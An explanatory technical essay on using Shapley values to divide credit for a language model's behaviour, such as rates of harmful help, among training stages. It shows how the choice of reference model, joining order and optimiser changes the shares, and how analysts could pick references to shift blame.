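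Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a version of the one in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), which estimates the effect of leaving out single training examples. They added up its estimates over each stage. This version did almost as well as theirs on handwritten digits, with an average correlation of 0.942 compared with 0.946, but much worse on CelebA, where its correlations were 0.44, 0.63 and 0.42.

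A high correlation shows that the method identifies which test examples a stage affected most, but not that it estimates the size of the effect correctly. If every estimate were half the true effect, or 0.2 too low, the correlation would still be perfect. Because a Shapley calculation averages and adds up effects, errors of this kind would carry over into the shares and could change their signs.

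Another of their tests provides some evidence that the estimates have the right signs. They split a single CivilComments run into ten stages and estimated how much each stage helped the model predict the religious term in a comment, which the model was not supposed to rely on. Retraining without the three stages with the largest positive estimates made the model worse at this prediction, and retraining without the two stages with negative estimates made it better.

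### Why early stages are harder

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of their estimate:

$$|\tau_S-\hat\tau_S|\le\frac{L_\gamma D_S^2}{2}\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-t_S)}.$$

*D<sub>S</sub>* is the combined size of the stage's updates, so doubling it quadruples the limit. *t<sub>S</sub>* is the stage's first update, so *K* − *t<sub>S</sub>* is the number of updates from there to the end of training. Λ measures how quickly nearby training runs can drift apart, and η is the highest learning rate. If ηΛ is 0.001, a stage that starts 1,000 updates earlier has an exponential factor about seven times as large. *L*<sub>γ</sub> depends on how sharply the loss and the score can curve, and it grows with the number of remaining updates.

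The CelebA correlations rise from the first stage to the last, as the formula would suggest, but the X-ray correlations do not. The third stage had the lowest X-ray correlation on the test images from all three countries. This doesn't contradict the formula, which only limits how large the error can be, but an analyst can't assume that estimates for late stages are accurate. The final stage needs no estimate, because no later stage has to be rerun and the model without it is the last checkpoint before it.

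Pretraining would be the hardest case, because it comes first and changes the weights enormously. The experiments with photographs, comments and X-rays don't test it. The CivilComments models start from a pretrained Gemma 3 with an added layer for classifying comments, so the model with no stages is Gemma 3 itself, presumably with the new layer still untrained. Whatever Gemma learned about toxic language in pretraining is part of the reference, so none of the three stages gets credit for it. Only the small networks for handwritten digits could have started from entirely random weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whether the method works for very large models is still an open question.

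### Leaving out one stage at a time

With two or more stages, leaving out one at a time never produces the empty coalition. In the invented game, this gives effects of +0.05 for pretraining, −0.05 for instruction tuning and −0.75 for safety tuning. Each effect is the stage's contribution when it joins last, which has a weight of only one third in the Shapley value. The effects would be the same if the empty coalition scored 0.90 instead of 0.

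An analyst still has to choose a model to replace pretraining when that stage is missing. If instruction tuning and safety tuning start from random weights, their payoff together is 0, so pretraining has an effect of +0.05. If they start from the other developer's model, their payoff is 0.05 and pretraining has no effect. The choice doesn't change the effects of the two tuning stages.

The three effects add up to −0.75. If they were shares of the total change in score, the model with no stages would have to score 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80. In the example, the random network scores 0, the developer's pretrained checkpoint 0.30 and the other developer's model 0.90, so no candidate reference model has that score. The effects don't add up to the total change because the stages interact.

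The estimator's linearity hides this problem. It estimates the effect of removing several stages by adding up their separate effects, which assumes that the stages don't interact. In a game with those payoffs, each stage's Shapley value equals its estimated effect, and the empty coalition's payoff equals the full model's score minus the sum of those effects. An analyst who presents the estimates as Shapley shares is therefore using a reference score that nobody has measured.

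### Valuing data within each update

In-Run Data Shapley also works from a single training run, but it calculates Shapley values inside every update. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, developed it to value individual training examples. The players in an update are the examples in that update's batch. Suppose the model has weights *w<sub>t</sub>*, and let ℓ(*w*) be its loss on some validation text. The payoff of a set of examples *B* is how much the loss would fall if the update used only those examples:

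$$u_t(B)=\ell(w_t)-\ell\Bigl(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B}\nabla\ell_z(w_t)\Bigr).$$

Here ℓ<sub>*z*</sub> is the loss on training example *z*. (The original formula has the opposite sign.) If *B* is empty, the sum is zero, the weights don't change, and the payoff is zero. The reference for each update is therefore the current checkpoint, which changes as training goes on.

Calculating these values exactly would mean trying every subset of every batch, so Wang and colleagues approximate the change in loss. To first order, an example's value is the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the validation text's gradient. A more precise version subtracts a term for overlap with the other examples in the batch. In tests on GPT-2, the first-order version was usually within 10% of the actual change in loss and hardly slowed training down. The more precise version was usually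 within 4%, but training took about twice as long.

Adding up the values over the whole run gives each example its total. Apart from approximation errors, the values in one update sum to the fall in loss during that update, so over *T* updates the checkpoints in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\ell(w_t)-\ell(w_{t+1})\bigr]=\ell(w_0)-\ell(w_T).$$

The reference moves, but the total is still measured from the run's initial model. Adding up the values by stage credits each stage with the fall in loss between its first and last checkpoints, which is also the result when stages can join only in their real order.

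### Interactions across updates

The moving reference changes how examples share credit for their joint effect. For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, which starts at 0, and its validation loss is ½(1 − *w*)². Two identical training examples each have this same loss function, and the learning rate is 0.5. The table gives each example's credit for reducing the validation loss.

| When the examples are used | Method | First copy | Second copy | Total |
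|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the same update | In-Run | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| in successive updates | In-Run | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| in successive updates | retraining without each copy | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

When both copies are in the same update, they split the credit equally. When they are in successive updates, the first copy moves the weight from 0 to 0.5, which leaves the second less room to reduce the loss. The In-Run method measures the second copy's effect from the weight of 0.5, so that copy gets a quarter as much credit as the first. Retraining with either copy alone reduces the loss by 0.375, so the ordinary Shapley value gives them equal credit.

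Examples can interact in the In-Run game only if they are in the same batch. Two training stages never share a batch, so the method finds no interactions between them. An earlier stage still affects a later one by changing its starting checkpoint, but the later stage's data get all the resulting credit or blame, as under the real order.

For the same reason, the summed payoff does not quite equal the change in loss over the whole run if training had used only a subset of the data, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. Each update in the calculation starts from the checkpoint that the full dataset produced. In the example, the second copy alone has an In-Run payoff of 0.094, but training on it alone would have reduced the loss by 0.375.

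Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 shows the effect of the moving reference. They trained the model on a mixture of 16 kinds of text and evaluated it on a mathematical passage. General web pages had a positive value for the first few updates, then a negative one, and eventually a value close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages teach basics like grammar early in training. The same kind of page is worth less later because the method compares it with a model that has already learned those basics.

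The values are still useful for selecting data. About 16% of the training texts had negative values under the more precise version. A model retrained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer updates.

### When an empty update still moves the model

The current checkpoint is the natural reference only for plain gradient descent. With momentum, or with the Adam-type optimisers that developers generally use for language models, earlier gradients keep moving the weights even if the current batch is empty. The analyst must then choose the checkpoint before or after this drift as the reference. If the drift reduces the loss by *a* and the batch contains *n* examples, choosing the checkpoint before the drift gives each example an extra *a*/*n* of credit, which is the *d*/*n* rule applied to a single update.

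*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method by treating the optimiser's history as fixed during each update. Its formula includes the full drift term in every example's score. This doesn't affect the ranking of examples within an update, but it counts the drift once for each example, so the scores need not add up to the change in loss.

The optimiser also affects the data's Shapley values. Ding and colleagues estimated these values for the same examples and the same type of model by retraining, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. An analyst who replaces a missing stage with a public recipe therefore needs to specify both the substitute's data and its optimiser.

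## Arguments for choosing one reference model over another

Researchers who use Shapley values to explain single predictions have long argued about what value should replace an absent input. A model that scores loan applications needs a value for every field, so an analyst measuring what an applicant's income contributed has to substitute some other income. Researchers call these replacement values a baseline. Much of the debate about choosing a baseline, including the main proposals for settling it, also applies to training stages.

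### Baselines for input features

Sundararajan and Najmi call the simplest method Baseline Shapley. Write *x* for the input being explained, *x*′ for the baseline and *f* for the model. The payoff of a set *S* of features is

$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}),$$

which is the model's output when the features in *S* keep their own values and all the others take the baseline's.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a share. In an invented example, a model predicts a shop's revenue as price times quantity, and the prediction to explain is for a price of 1 and a quantity of 1.

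| Baseline | Neither feature | Price only | Quantity only | Both | Price's share | Quantity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| price 0, quantity 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| price 2, quantity 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The model predicts a revenue of 0 for both baselines, so the shares add up to 1 in both rows. But compared with a shop that charges 2, a price of 1 is a discount, so its share is negative.

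Sundararajan and Najmi prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies a set of conditions. Some are the usual ones, such as linearity, symmetry and a share of zero for features that the model ignores, and some are technical. Two are new. Changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its share, and if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its share. The theorem determines how to treat absent features once the analyst has supplied a model, an input and a baseline. It does not determine which baseline to choose, and both rows of the table satisfy its conditions.

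Two papers from 2026 show how much the choice can matter. Herren and colleagues computed shares for an input of (1, 1, 1) under four baselines. One of their functions includes 1.5 times the absolute value of the second feature. That feature's share was +1.50 with a baseline of zero, +0.31 on average over independent, normally distributed baselines, and −0.48 when the features were correlated. It was 0.00 when the baselines were all close to the input. They consider each baseline plausible in some circumstances but call them "far from interchangeable".

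*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains the predictions of neural networks that imitate physical simulations. In one problem, the input is a map of how easily fluid passes through each part of a porous material, and the output is the state at one point. The paper compares a baseline of zero permeability with one that uses each map's average. The shares of credit computed from the two baselines had a median correlation of −0.24. In a second problem, on diffusion and sorption, the median correlation was −0.02.

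When the baseline is zero permeability, a cell set to the baseline blocks the flow, so the cells around the point of interest control whether fluid can pass and get most of the credit. When the baseline is the average permeability, fluid can pass everywhere and cells across the whole map get credit. Using an untrained network as the reference model for training stages has a similar effect to the zero baseline, because safety tuning can't reduce harmful help that the network is unable to give.

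### Where training stages differ from features

Stage replacement is Baseline Shapley with stages in place of features, so the arithmetic is the same and the uniqueness theorem has the same limit.

Unlike features, training stages have an order. An analyst can swap any set of features at once, but tuning has to act on weights that some earlier process produced. The analyst of a stage game can therefore also choose to allow only the real order, which confines the reference model's influence to the first stage.

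A developer can also leave a stage out entirely, for example by skipping safety tuning and running everything else. By contrast, an input feature always needs a replacement value, because a fixed model can't take an input with a field missing. Sundararajan and Najmi list some older methods that retrain the model on every subset of the features, and these are closer to a stage game than Baseline Shapley is. Pretraining is the only stage that always needs a substitute, because later stages have to start from some set of weights.

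Rerunning training stages takes far more compute than trying another baseline. Stiller and colleagues needed one to two hours on a single GPU for reference calculations on two-dimensional problems, using 300,000 model evaluations. In a stage game, a new starting model can require a training run for each coalition.

The comparison with feature baselines is weakest in how later stages act. Changing a feature's baseline changes the input to *f*, but *f* itself stays the same and usually gives the same output for the same input. A reference model is what the later stages train. In reinforcement learning it also generates the answers it is trained on, so a new reference brings new training data. Training also involves chance, so if a share moves from +2 to −1 points after a change of reference, the analyst needs repeated runs to know whether the new reference caused the shift.

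### Using a neutral reference

One argument for a neutral reference model is that the shares would then describe the training stages without depending on the reference. This argument assumes that the behaviour has a neutral value and that a model with that value is itself neutral.

Some behaviours do have a neutral value. A model that ignores a user's opinions should agree with them about half the time on two-sided questions. Harmful help has no such midpoint. In their survey of Shapley methods, Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral baseline "may not exist", and they show how arbitrary a baseline of all zeros can be by explaining one linear model's prediction for one man. His gender gets a share of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, although the model and the man are the same. An untrained network has a similar problem as a baseline, since it scores zero on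 both harmful help and refusals, which is the best possible score for the first and the worst for the second.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) answer this objection well in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* by taking the neutral value from the decision that the model informs. If a bank refuses credit whenever the predicted risk of default is above 50%, then 50% is neutral, because a prediction there favours neither choice. In tests on synthetic data and credit card defaults, theirs was the only baseline for which replacing features one by one steadily reduced the model's confidence to zero on both datasets.

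An analyst can do the same for harmful help. Suppose a company releases a model only if it answers fewer than 10% of harmful requests. The neutral payoff is then 0.10. The deployed model in the invented game has a payoff of 0.05, so the shares add up to −0.05, which is the margin by which it passed. A payoff of 0.10 is neutral only for that company. A company with a 2% limit would get a total of +0.03.

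The second assumption is harder to defend, because very different models can have the same neutral score. Izzo and colleagues face a similar problem with inputs, since infinitely many combinations of feature values can put a simple network exactly at the threshold. They narrow the choice by setting every feature to the same percentile of its range, reversed for features that lower the output, but pretraining runs have no obvious percentiles to use in this way.

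Suppose two reference models both answer 10% of harmful requests. One is too weak to help more often, while the other is capable but refuses. The developer's instruction tuning raises the weak model's payoff to 0.25. It wears away the capable model's refusals and raises its payoff to 0.70. After safety tuning, with or without instruction tuning, both models have a payoff of 0.05. Under stage replacement, the shares are:

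| Neutral reference | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Safety tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak model | +0.167 | +0.117 | −0.333 | −0.05 |
| capable model that refuses | +0.092 | +0.267 | −0.408 | −0.05 |

Instruction tuning gets more than twice as much blame in the second row, so a neutral score doesn't determine the shares. An analyst could avoid choosing between the models by writing 0.10 into the empty coalition's row, but that is score substitution, which gives credit even to a stage that does nothing. A threshold is a good standard for judging the deployed model's score, but it doesn't determine which reference model to use when dividing that score among stages.

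### Averaging over many references

If no single reference is neutral, an analyst might use many and average the results. Chen and colleagues report that this is common for features, and Sundararajan and Najmi suggest it when no single baseline is compelling. Because shares combine linearly, each stage's final share is the average of its shares under each reference.

The average depends on which references go into it. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a model that recommends applicants to a moving company based only on sex, accepting every man and no woman. A male applicant gets a score of 1, and his sex has a share of 1 relative to any woman and 0 relative to any man. Since 90% of applicants are men, averaging over actual applicants gives his sex a share of 0.10, while averaging equally over all combinations of features gives 0.50.

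An average over reference models could undervalue common safeguards in the same way, making them look less effective simply because other developers use them too. Suppose a developer's safety tuning lowers harmful help by 0.75 relative to models without safety tuning and by nothing relative to models with equally good tuning. If half of the references have no safety tuning, the tuning's average share is −0.375. If only a tenth have none, it is −0.075.

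The weights can also determine whether a stage's share is positive or negative. In the invented game, averaging over the random network and the other developer's model gives pretraining a positive share if the random network gets more than about 40% of the weight and a negative one if it gets less. The game gives no reason to prefer one weighting over another.

One advantage of averaging, Merrick and Taly point out, is that the separate shares let an analyst attach a confidence interval to the result. But the interval measures how precisely the analyst knows the average, and it shrinks as the number of references grows, even if their shares differ widely. Suppose that half of 100 references give a stage a share of +0.30 and the other half give it −0.30. The average is 0, with a 95% interval of about ±0.06. A reader would conclude that the stage has almost no effect, although no reference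 gives that result. Plotting all 100 shares would prevent this mistake.

Averaging over reference models does make sense when the weights come from outside the analysis. With random seeds, for example, the initialisation scheme determines how likely each starting network is. Averaging can also measure the effect of withdrawing a product. If 70% of its users would switch to one rival and 30% to another, an average with those weights gives the expected change in the help they get.

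### Asking "rather than what?"

Merrick and Taly interpret shares as contrastive explanations, an idea they connect to research in cognitive psychology. A share helps explain why a model gave one output rather than the output for a reference. On this view, the analyst first finds out which contrast a person has in mind, then chooses a reference to match.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's lending example, an applicant who has been refused a loan can't become younger but can finish school. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets a share of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

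A developer who is debugging a model usually wants to know why it behaves worse than the previous release. The previous release is then the reference, and each absent stage goes back to its old version. Suppose the developer kept the same pretraining but changed the instruction data and the safety data, and the rate of harmful help rose from 2% to 5%. With only the new instruction data it would have been 6%, and with only the new safety data 2%. The shares are

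$$\phi_I=\tfrac12(0.06-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.05-0.02)=+0.035,$$

$$\phi_S=\tfrac12(0.02-0.02)+\tfrac12(0.05-0.06)=-0.005.$$

The new instruction data caused the problem, and the new safety data helped slightly. Pretraining, like the loan applicant's age, gets zero credit because it didn't change. Using a random network as the reference would have given pretraining a large share, which wouldn't help find the fault.

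An auditor assigning blame needs a different reference model, one whose developers followed expected practice at every stage, because people generally blame a company for falling short of what they could reasonably expect. A stage that met that standard then gets no blame, even if the audited model's dangerous abilities depend heavily on it.

Suppose one company supplies a pretrained model without filtering its data properly, and another company tunes it with too little safety data. Either precaution alone would have kept the rate of harmful help at 5%, but without both it reaches 40%. Each company gets half of the increase, or 17.5 points. If stages could join only in their real order, the second company would get all 35 points, because the supplier's failure did no harm until the second company's failure. The auditor therefore has to decide which joining orders to allow as well as which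 reference model to use. There also has to be an agreed standard for what each developer should have done, since a Shapley calculation can't supply one, and someone has to build models that meet it.

A buyer comparing two models has the clearest choice of reference, which is the other model. But, as with marginal risk, the two models' scores are usually enough. Knowing each stage's share of the difference is useful only if the buyer can purchase stages separately, for instance by taking one developer's pretrained model and paying someone else to tune it.

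One objection is that many people who ask why a model behaves badly have no contrast in mind, or have several. The analyst can then calculate shares for each plausible contrast and label each set with the contrast it uses. This can show that two people who seem to disagree are answering different questions, though it won't produce a single answer. In the dispute over sycophancy in base models, for instance, each side could have been right about the models it had tested.

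A more technical objection is that naming a reference model doesn't determine how it enters the game, and different ways of entering it can change the sign of a stage's share. The solution is to choose what each stage is compared with, such as no tuning, last year's tuning or a standard recipe, and run that when the stage is absent.

This proposal has the best case of those here because it bases the reference on what someone wants to know, while neutrality and averaging base it on the models themselves. However, it leaves the choice of contrast open to abuse.

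### Using only references that someone can run

A stage's share depends on what would have happened without it. One could therefore require the analyst to be able to build and test every model in the calculation. This would rule out another company's unreleased checkpoint and any score the analyst assumed rather than measured.

A coalition that can be run may still lack a clear definition. Diehl and Wilson discuss this problem for methods that divide credit among training examples in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025). Their example is a linear regression with 100 variables, fitted to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. An analyst might switch to a method that still works with little data, or give those small sets the same payoff as no data. Both choices are reasonable, but they can lead to different values.

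Similarly, a developer's recipe for a training stage specifies how to tune a pretrained model, including the learning rate and the number of steps, but not how to tune random weights. The analyst can run the original settings unchanged or look for settings that suit an untrained network, and nothing the developer did shows which is right.

A second difficulty is that only the developer can start from an unpublished checkpoint. If the developer and an outsider each use the best reference available to them, they may publish different shares for the same stage of the same model.

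Analysts may also be tempted to replace the question with one that is more feasible to answer. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) measures how much each contributor's images matter to an image generator. It defines each coalition's payoff using a model trained on that coalition's data, then replaces the training with an approximation that takes less compute. This is reasonable as long as the approximate payoffs stay close to the real ones. *ShapleyLaw* goes further and assigns a value to each language in a pretraining corpus from a single training run, which isn't enough to tell what a model trained without that language would have been like.

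A possible compromise is to run the whole stage game on small models. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* describes a similar approach, in which some researchers reuse values from simpler models to reduce the computation needed to value fine-tuning data. The shares would be real measurements, but only of the small models, so the analyst would need to check at least a few coalitions at full size.

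Feasibility is a better reason to rule out a reference model than to choose one. The analyst can start with the references that fit the question and discard those that nobody can run. If none remains, it is better to publish the difference between two scores without dividing it among stages.

### Choosing a reference to shift blame

Diehl and Wilson argue that a dishonest analyst can search through reasonable ways of defining the payoffs and pick one that favours certain contributors. An honest analyst finds no principled reason to prefer any of them. Their work concerns training examples, but the argument also applies to training stages, because the choice of reference doesn't alter the deployed model and so nobody can detect a self-serving choice by testing the product.

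They measure the problem by the largest difference in a contributor's result across a set of defensible definitions. Across the five analyses of the invented game, that difference is 0.458 for instruction tuning and 0.442 for pretraining. Both differences are larger than either stage's share in any of the five analyses.

A company accused of pretraining on dangerous text has an incentive to choose the permissive rival as its reference, because pretraining then gets credit for reducing harm. A contractor that sells safety tuning would choose the same rival, because that reference gives tuning the largest share of the credit. A critic of the company would choose the untrained network. All three could describe their references accurately and do the arithmetic correctly.

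Less visible choices can matter just as much. One option that Diehl and Wilson consider is to treat any model trained on very little data as untrained. They note that a popular software package for valuing data ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default. A similar rule for stages would give tuning without pretraining the untrained network's score. In the earlier invented example with loss as the payoff, instruction tuning alone lowered the loss from 11.8 to 7.0 nats, and its share was a reduction of 2.45. Under the new rule, its payoff alone would be 11.8, and its share would be

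$$\tfrac12(11.8-11.8)+\tfrac12(2.5-2.4)=0.05\ \text{nats}.$$

The rule is defensible, perhaps sensible, but it cuts the share by a factor of about fifty. A reader who saw only the name of the reference model would not know about this reduction.

Readers may also be poor judges of whether a reference is appropriate. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed people explanations of risk scores based on eight versions of the Shapley value. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version clearly improved the accuracy of their decisions, but with a baseline of average values, the odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.5 times those with no explanation. Participants noticed some differences between versions, and found explanations with a baseline of zero confusing. But the study gives no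 reason to think that a reference is suitable because its shares are convincing. The study covered features in tabular data, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with training stages.

The simplest safeguard is to name the reference before calculating any shares. It also helps to let someone with no stake in the result choose it. If the analyst publishes every coalition's payoff, readers can try other joining orders or a different score for the empty coalition without any training, though trying a new starting model would still require new runs. Diehl and Wilson suggest that researchers often skip such checks because even one set of values takes a lot of computation. They also point out that an honest analyst can find out how far the results could move by running the same search a dishonest one would.

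### What to publish with the shares

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys explanation methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. It proposes a checklist for stating those assumptions, including the reference. Stiller and colleagues likewise advise publishing the baseline with the shares, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered.

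"The base model" is too vague a description of the reference for training stages. The analyst should report the exact checkpoint, its score, the prompt and scoring rule behind that score, what replaced each absent stage, and which joining orders were allowed. For the invented game, a clear statement would be, "Starting from the developer's own pretrained checkpoint, and averaging over both orders, instruction tuning raised harmful help by 22.5 points and safety tuning lowered it by 47.5." Without the checkpoint and the orders, a reader can't interpret the 47.5-point reduction.

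The analyst should also state which stages' shares keep the same sign when the reference changes. Trying several references would show this directly, but the Shapley formula allows a useful check without running any of them. Under stage replacement, pretraining is added before a given tuning stage in half of all orders. The tuning stage's share is therefore the average of its mean effect on the developer's own pretrained checkpoint and its mean effect on the reference model, and only the second depends on the choice of reference.

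| Stage | Mean effect on the developer's checkpoint | What the stage would have to do to the reference model for its share to change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +0.133 | lower harmful help by more than 0.133 on average |
| Safety tuning | −0.567 | raise harmful help by more than 0.567 on average |

In the three-stage game, a stage's mean effect on the reference is two thirds of its effect on the reference alone plus one third of its effect after the other tuning stage. For the other developer's model, instruction tuning's effects are −0.30 and −0.10, so the mean is −0.233, which is more than enough to make its share negative. Safety tuning's share seems much less likely to change sign. For that to happen, safety tuning would have to make the reference model much more harmful.

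Pretraining has no such protection, because the reference replaces it directly. Pretraining's share is the difference between the average for the developer's checkpoint and the average for the reference, each taken over the same four combinations of tuning. The developer's average is 0.267. Pretraining gets blame if the reference's average is lower and credit if it is higher, so the analyst should publish the 0.267 along with the share.
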